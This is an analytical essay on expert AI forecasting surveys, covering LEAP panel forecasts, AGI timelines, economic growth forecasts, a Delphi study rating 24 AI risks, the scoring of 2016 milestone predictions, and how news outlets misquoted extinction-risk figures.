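The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Members make forecasts each month and write down their reasons. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. In the panel's first report, Murphy and colleagues explain that they wanted prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The panel is therefore a better guide to the advice a government is likely to hear than to the average opinion among AI researchers. It also depends on experts being willing to return for surveys that each took the median expert 44 minutes.

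Two other groups, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament organized by a US intelligence research agency. They have shown skill at short-term questions, but that skill may not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2050.

In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. In Field and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than people at frontier companies. LEAP's surveys could have missed a similar difference, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, and only fairly large differences would stand out in groups of this size.

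LEAP's questions come with background figures, which can steer the answers. When the institute asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it gave 2% as the starting point, and the median expert forecast 18%. A later version of the source put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the report uses the midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold increase would have forecast 37% if the question had given 4.1%.

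### The same people nine months later

In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the same change as if each had moved 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8. Superforecasters moved more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public hardly moved at all. The experts' change looks larger when measured by the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome, which rose from 38% to 53%. But that measure counts even an expert who first gave level 7 a 40% chance and level 8 a 39% chance, then swapped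 the two.

The institute could match each person's answers, so it could also see individual changes that don't show in the averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters, about two thirds as many as were on the original panel. Departures can't explain the change among those who stayed, but the people who left may have changed their minds differently. Members may also become less typical of their professions over time, since few economists outside the panel think about AI forecasts every month.

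The public group's answers need to be read with more caution. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew's figures for a very similar question were 56% and 17%. The expert figures are nearly the same, but the public figures differ by 25 points. Pew's public was a random sample, whereas LEAP's consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't remove an unusual interest in the subject. Opinion may also have changed between the surveys, but the gap between experts and the public still depends heavily on how the organizers recruit the public.

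### When would a majority agree that AGI exists?

The 2026 survey also asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

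The median expert gave an 80% probability. Panelists then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming that it happens before 2100. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the overall probability for each year, we have to multiply by the 80%:

| By the end of | Probability if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
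| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply an overall probability of roughly 40% by 2050, reaching 50% around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers and needn't describe any one person's view. The institute's heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaves out the condition. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

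LEAP's date of about 2057 is 15 years later than ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, although LEAP's target is easier in several ways. The system need not do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person. But it must outperform very good professionals, and a majority of panelists must accept that it has, which could take years. The samples also differ, and ESPAI's respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The wording may also matter, because LEAP's definition refers to "every" occupation and ESPAI's respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations.

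Superforecasters again expected faster progress than the experts on a narrower question. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. In the 2025 surveys, superforecasters had overall expected slightly less progress than experts.

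### A share mistaken for a probability

Respondents to the AGI question forecast what the panel will agree on rather than whether AGI will exist. An earlier question of this type caused a dispute. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI surpasses freelance software engineers, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in months or days.

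The question asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of the progress that had happened. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid", which is not the same as giving rapid progress a 23% probability.

Suppose a panelist thinks the rapid scenario has a 10% chance. If it comes true, she expects 90% of her colleagues to choose it, since a few will be hard to convince. If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because some people are easily impressed. On average, she expects 22.5% to choose it (10% of 90% plus 90% of 15%). She has answered the question correctly, but a reader of the report would think she considers the scenario more than twice as likely as she does.

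The error can go in either direction. The table shows what probability of the rapid scenario corresponds to an expected share of 23% under different assumptions about the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it comes true | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The share equals the probability if every panelist judges correctly. Otherwise we would need to know what each respondent thinks of the other panelists, and the survey had no question about that.

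In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with first noticing the problem. The original report contained three versions of the question: the survey asked what share of panelists would choose a scenario, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose it, and the main text gave the probability of the scenario itself. titotal argues that if the organizers confused these, many respondents probably did too, especially since the question was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread it. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of expected shares and plain probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

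Even a careful respondent needed to know how the institute would score the answer. The institute uses squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, 23% in the example. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 15%, the share in the more likely case.

The institute asked in this way partly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a forecast of the panel's votes is easier to score than a forecast of the scenario itself. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also argued that asking about the panel separates a forecast from the respondent's own stubbornness, since a person who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict how others will vote. But readers can't tell from a single answer whether a respondent doubts the scenario or the panel. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability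 and adding a question about the panel that the institute can score. This design seems better because it gives readers the number they want and still tests accuracy.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the main findings. That is fair, since the question was one of 18 and the findings had other support, though few of the other questions were about AI progress as a whole.

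Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. The first report summarized this as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels". People who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, but setting the lowest option so high may make "moderate" look like the cautious choice. Some panelists, however, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

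### Large advances, modest growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper from March 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, but asked for probabilities. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. All three figures are below LEAP's 23%, but this is only weak evidence that asking for a share pushed LEAP's answers up, because the respondents and dates also differed.

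The five groups were 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) completed the survey, and the organizers excluded 26 of those for not meeting the criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those who didn't, so the organizers weighted their answers by experience and region.

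The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth. It combines the company and policy groups as "AI experts".

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

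Growth averaged 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, so the economists' forecast implied almost no acceleration, even though they gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. This is partly because most of that probability was for moderate progress. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth, which raises the overall forecast by about a seventh of a point.

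Economists most often cited slow adoption to explain why they thought machines better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks would add so little to growth. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many firms use it, and economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Slow adoption explains the forecast for 2025–2029, since a system that arrives in 2030 can't raise growth in 2027. It is a less convincing explanation for the late 2040s, when firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt the technology. The AI experts' forecast for that period was nearly two points higher than the economists'.

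Economists also expected other forces to slow the economy, including an aging population, less immigration and trade wars, so their 2.5% forecast is less cautious than it looks. Most of the government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the late 2020s are around 2%, and the two for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. Small differences in growth also add up. By 2050, the economy would be about 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' main forecast.

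Respondents disagreed widely about the rapid scenario. Two economists might both give it a 14% chance but disagree about its economic effects, with one expecting growth of 2% if it happens and the other 8%. Karger and colleagues calculated that disagreements of this kind account for most of the variation in long-run forecasts. However, the scenarios stop at 2030. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may still disagree about what it will be able to do in 2045, and this calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

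Economists expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 58.3% in 2050. They expected it to fall to 59.2% in the slow-progress scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one, a difference of about 11 million people.

Economists and the public had different policy preferences even though their main growth forecasts for the late 2020s were almost the same. Only 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public.

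### Three rounds on 24 risks

In a Delphi study, organizers show participants the group's anonymous answers and reasons, then let them revise their own. This can correct misunderstandings and spread useful information. It can also pull people toward the majority view, although anonymity keeps them from deferring to famous colleagues.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran three such rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own list or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The team acknowledges that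 such volunteers may worry more about AI risks than other experts do.

Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they add "pragmatic" ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe without new safeguards for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

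| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With pragmatic safeguards, only five did, and the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

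The experts also rated users and the general public as most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but put most of the responsibility for acting on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. When all participants chose three main concerns from the full list of risks, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity, perhaps because participants were now judging risks outside their specialties.

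### What counts as a catastrophe

The figure of 18 out of 24 depends heavily on the definition of "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. On average, the panel gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks by 2030. An expert who saw a 21% chance of more than a million deaths would give that answer, but so would one who saw a 1% chance of that many deaths and a further 20% chance of losses over $100 billion with far fewer deaths.

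For comparison, Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that five large technology companies made about $448 billion in capital investments in 2025. A loss of $100 billion is serious, but few readers would think of a loss that size when they hear about an AI catastrophe.

The Delphi team first set the limit for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap, since the next level down, "severe", ends at $10 billion. Over five years, a problem that costs $10 billion a year adds up to $50 billion, which fits neither level, and one that costs $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion. An expert who added up the losses could therefore have rated an existing problem as a catastrophe even if it got no worse.

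Estimates are much lower when the definition of a disaster is stricter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those counted only disasters that kill about 800 million people. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from differences between the forecasters. A version of the Delphi study with separate questions about deaths and financial losses would help.

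The answer format may also have raised the figures. Even with pragmatic safeguards, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. People asked to divide 100% among five boxes may put a few percent in each, and averages give full weight to the highest answers.

The organizers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The interval for false information extends below 10%. Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them) and one event could account for several. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

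The project's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents the 18 of 24 as its first finding and argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper supports this claim by citing sources on the safety guidelines of two US agencies that manage dams. This comparison is reasonable only if the percentages estimate how often the harm would occur and "catastrophe" means something similar in both cases. But the paper says that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

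## How earlier answers compare with what happened

The only way to tell whether experts' percentages match real frequencies is to compare them with what happened. Nobody can score the best-known dates yet, because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hasn't arrived. But respondents in 2016 and 2023 also estimated when AI would be able to do dozens of narrower tasks, and some of those dates have passed.

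### Eight milestones

The table compares eight forecasts with the state of AI in October 2026. The years forecast in 2016 come from Grace and colleagues, while the wording and the 2028 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. An LLM is a large language model, and fine-tuning means training a model further on new material. Several verdicts are judgments because nobody has run an official test.

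| Milestone, with key words from the question | 50% year | State in October 2026 | Does the wording settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 (2016 survey) | Met in 2025 | Yes |
| "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans" | 2028 or earlier (2023 survey) | Very probably met early | Yes, any gain on a benchmark chosen beforehand counts |
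| "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing" | 2028 or earlier (2023 survey) | Very probably met early | Partly, "secure" has no threshold |
| Translate like "a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" | 2024 (2016 survey) | Probably met on time | No, there is no agreed test |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", seeing only video of the screen | 2022 (2016 survey) | No clear public success | Yes, if somebody tries |
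| "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 2027 (2016 survey) | Open | Only if a song charts |
| A novel or story "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 (2016 survey), about 2030 (2023 survey) | Open | Only if a book makes the list |
| Truck driving: machines "accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2027 (2016 survey) | Open, probably late | Partly, the job varies |

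The forecast for the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, looks worst. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human had scored 90. (The problems had been public for almost a year, so training data may have helped the model.) In 2016, among respondents asked to name years rather than probabilities, the median forecast gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best human contestants within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35. DeepSeek's result came after about nine and a half years, by which time that forecast implied a chance of roughly 6%.

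Reaching the Putnam milestone by 2025 doesn't refute the 2016 forecast that gave it a 6% chance, because about one in sixteen events with that chance should happen. One event is even weaker evidence against a 50% year, meaning the year by which respondents gave a milestone a 50% chance. A single result can still favor one forecaster over another. If somebody in 2016 had given the same milestone a 50% chance by 2025, the result would favor that person's forecast by about eight to one. Respondents had also changed their forecasts before the milestone was reached, and by 2023 their 50% year for the Putnam was less than ten years away.

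When a survey asks whether a task will be feasible instead of whether anyone will have done it, the forecasts can be impossible to check. The 2016 forecast for StarCraft is an example. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it received game data through a special interface instead of watching the screen. Labs then mostly moved on to other problems. If one of them had kept going, it might well have succeeded with video, and the 2016 forecast would have been right.

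It is also hard to judge whether AI has met the two cultural milestones, a song good enough for the Top 40 and a novel good enough for the best-seller list. In November 2025, the AI-generated song "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, which takes only a few thousand sales. It isn't clear whether that makes it "good enough" for the Top 40, because reaching the Top 40 also depends on promotion and on how listeners feel about machine-made music. A novel could likewise be good enough for the best-seller list but sell too few copies to reach it.

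The forecast date for the novel has also moved a great deal without any such book appearing. It was 2049 in the 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2034 for the 2019 survey. That paper also gives 2059 for the 2016 survey, ten years later than the original paper. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait fell by more than half between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, bringing the date to about 2030, which implies a 2022 forecast of 2036 or later. The forecast has changed so much that the 2016 date probably had little basis.

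For truck driving, the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 survey. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but a few highway routes are a small part of what truck drivers do. The milestone also requires machines to be cheaper than human drivers, which outsiders can't easily check while companies are still spending heavily on development.

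### Scoring all 32 tasks from 2016

The choice of these eight milestones can make the respondents look more or less accurate. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 survey. In February 2023 he judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of them, and he estimated from the median answers that respondents would have expected about 9. One of the 10 was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2016 forecast for this was less than four years, and the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019.

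Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to come 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concludes that the researchers did fairly well and that people who distrusted their forecasts should trust them slightly more.

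Someone who gave every task a 30% chance, without reading the descriptions, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers were therefore good at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve but not very good at predicting which ones. Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down to the nearest stated value, which he thought was a little unfair to the researchers, doesn't explain this result. Using his table to estimate the probabilities between the stated values gives a score of about 0.22.

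Respondents did know something about the order in which AI would master the tasks. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. That draw was unlucky, but the average over all possible reassignments, about 0.27, is still clearly worse than 0.21. Respondents' main mistake was to expect too much progress in games and robotics and too little in writing text and code. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant within five and a half years, and of writing simple Python code within ten, but AI managed the Python code first.

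The verdicts are also somewhat subjective. Soon after publication, Levermore changed his mind about two tasks, and the score went from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole change in score came from one of them, whether an AI can concisely explain its moves in a computer game. His verdict that the Atari milestone had not been achieved is debatable too. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard test, but the milestone's wording is "all Atari games".

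In the 2016 aggregate forecast, 20 of the 32 tasks had at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026. At least 10 of those 20 should therefore have become feasible. Levermore had counted 8 of them by February 2023. Four more have very probably become feasible since then: translation, writing a high-school history essay that earns a high grade, reading a text aloud like a voice actor, and recognizing an object after seeing one picture of it. That makes about 12 of 20, which is what reasonably calibrated forecasters should expect. Of the other eight, six involve games or robots.

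Later rounds of ESPAI can't replace this kind of scoring. The organizers kept asking about all the tasks from 2016, including those that AI may already have achieved. Respondents who thought a task was already feasible could answer zero years, but others who hadn't noticed, or who read the wording more strictly, would still move the combined date into the future. This may partly explain why 15 of 18 tasks had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, even though AI had improved so much.

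### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks avoid most arguments about wording because they produce a number. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming-contest problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% on the hardest problems for 2026. GPT-5.2 has already reached 33% on one problem set, more than twice the forecast, though results may differ on other sets.

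In spring 2026 the institute also asked the panel to forecast the best "80% time horizon" any model would reach by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The panel expected 3.4 hours. In May a model reached 3.1 hours, 91% of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. Unless the measurements are badly off, the forecast will probably be too low.

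The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that helped analyze the results, most of the 421 participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. The participants therefore resembled the guests at the Summit on Existential Security much more than ESPAI's conference authors, though they included some very good forecasters.

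| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
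| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The RE-Bench result also supports the first table's early date for fine-tuning, because one of the benchmark's seven problems is to fine-tune GPT-2, an older language model. The support is indirect because the score is an average over only five of those problems.

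Participants overestimated two things, public concern and scores on SWE-Bench Verified. The SWE-Bench error may be due more to flaws in the test than to the abilities of AI. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, and estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems had errors. But OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found in February 2026 that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%. Models could then reach a forecast of 88% only by passing some faulty tests, either by luck or because they had seen the answers.

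The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors nearly canceled out in the combined median.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which participants underestimated even though they expected faster AI progress than nearly anyone else. The survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, participants who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

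Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Because the ratings are a company's judgment of its own products, they are weaker evidence about AI than a benchmark score.

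Many participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of the 906 ranges did. This is only limited evidence that participants were well calibrated, because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, which makes the result closer to seven tests than to 906. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the right answer.

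### Why the resolved cases mislead

Suppose respondents in 2016 were perfectly calibrated and gave each of ten milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2050. By 2026, perhaps one has happened, 24 years before that date. Anyone who looks only at the milestones AI has reached, which are the ones that make news, will conclude that the researchers were far too cautious. But the other nine are consistent with the forecasts.

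This is why the Putnam result alone can't show that researchers underestimate AI. If researchers gave a milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2050, it could have come early by 2026, but it couldn't yet be late. The fair test, which Levermore used, is to take every forecast, including those for milestones that haven't happened, and work out how many should have come true by now.

Predictions of human-level AI are biased in the opposite direction. For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that expertise does little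 to improve these predictions.

Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed by then was too early. Someone who wrote in 1970 that it would take 100 years may have been right, but nobody could count that as a success yet. The failed predictions therefore show that some people were too optimistic, but not how many.

The usual objection to the study is that its compilers gathered whatever predictions they could find in books, articles and online, so it had no sampling frame and no response rate. People who expect a dramatic event within their readers' lifetimes are more likely to write about it, and publishers are more likely to publish their predictions. Michie's 1972 poll of a defined group supports this objection, because its median of about 50 years is well outside the 15-to-25-year range. The objection weakens the conclusion about AI experts in general,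 but the study is still a good reason to distrust individual experts who publish confident dates.

The 2024 ESPAI forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI within 18 years falls in that range. Researchers forecast a much longer wait in 2016, so they haven't simply been repeating "about 20 years", and falling in the range isn't enough reason to dismiss the 2024 forecast.

### From benchmarks to HLMI

In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). So even if people who predict benchmarks well also predict HLMI well, a year of results on five benchmarks couldn't show which group's HLMI dates deserve more weight.

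Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still differ by decades on when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. RE-Bench problems are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Two people may therefore expect the same above-human score, but one may take it as a sign that machines will soon do AI research while the other thinks most of the hard work remains.

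HLMI also covers *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest one. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks ten years earlier than researchers expected and the other half ten years later. The average error is zero, but HLMI comes late if the slowest task is in the second half. The 2016 forecasts were wrong in roughly this way, since progress was faster than expected on text and code and slower on robotics. Benchmarks mostly cover the tasks AI can do earlier than expected, because people build them for tasks that computers can attempt and a program can grade.

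Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short term also do so in the long term. The errors of 2025 and 2026 are a reason to expect more progress in software and mathematics over the next year or two than the typical expert does. We can't use them to decide whether to believe the 2042 date for HLMI or the 2098 date for full automation of labor, because the same population of researchers gave both.

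## How the results are quoted in media, forecasting and policy

News outlets were reporting the results of the 2023 ESPAI by January 4, 2024. Several said there was a 5% chance of human extinction, although none of the survey's questions asked about extinction alone.

### How a question became "5%"

The figure comes from 1,321 answers to the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The table shows how it got from there to a *New Scientist* headline. Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in* (2024) reproduces that headline.

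| Step | What remains | What the step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | – |
| Taking the median | 5% | The spread (the mean was 16.2%, and 47% gave at least 10%) |
| Choosing one version | 5% | The loss-of-control version, with a median of 10% |
| Shortening the event | 5% for extinction | Disempowerment |
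| Headline | "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists" | That 5% is the middle one of many guesses |

Dropping the disempowerment clause probably matters most, since Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the answers. The last step also replaces a statement about what researchers think with a claim about what will happen.

Other outlets made different errors. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, the survey found a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But 5% was the median for the general version of the question, and the version about loss of control had a median of 10%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) calls 5% the "average estimate", and IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think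 There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls it the mean, but the mean was more than three times as high. IFLScience's account is still one of the more informative ones, because it quotes the paper on how the answers varied with the wording.

Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes; among the optimists, 48% did. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported the 48% as a share of all participants and left out "at least". Semafor used the 58% but also left out "at least", so a researcher who answered 50% was reported as answering 5%. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept "or greater", but changed "extremely bad" outcomes to an "extinction-level event".

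Some of these mistakes make researchers sound more worried than they were and others less, so a preference for alarming stories can't explain them all. Medians of probabilities are also easy to misread. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had already explained that a median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. Accurate descriptions can be short, though. Scientific American included the disempowerment clause in its description of the question and reported that half of respondents had answered 5% or more.

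The caveats in news coverage could also be inaccurate. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, quotes Grace's comment that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more informative than the exact percentage, which the headline had featured. It also quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who warned that such surveys have a poor record. The evidence given was a 2012 study, presumably Armstrong and Sotala's, said to have found experts' predictions no more accurate than the public's. But that study showed that the two groups gave similar dates, not that they were equally accurate.

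### "Half of AI researchers"

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said in a talk that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". This older slogan comes from the 2022 survey, and BroBible quotes it in *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*.

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk rests on few responses, as Sundin points out in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Only 162 people answered the loss-of-control version of the question, and 81 of them gave 10% or more. The claim lost more of its wording as it spread. In *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark left out loss of control and wrote that half of researchers saw a 10% or higher risk of extinction from AI. In the *New York Times*, the historian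 Yuval Noah Harari wrote of "over 700 top academics", which was roughly the number of people who took the whole survey.

Sundin divides the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and gets a response rate of 4%. This is also a mistake, because the organizers showed that version only to a random subset of respondents. But with only 162 answers, chance alone leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the true share among researchers willing to respond could be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

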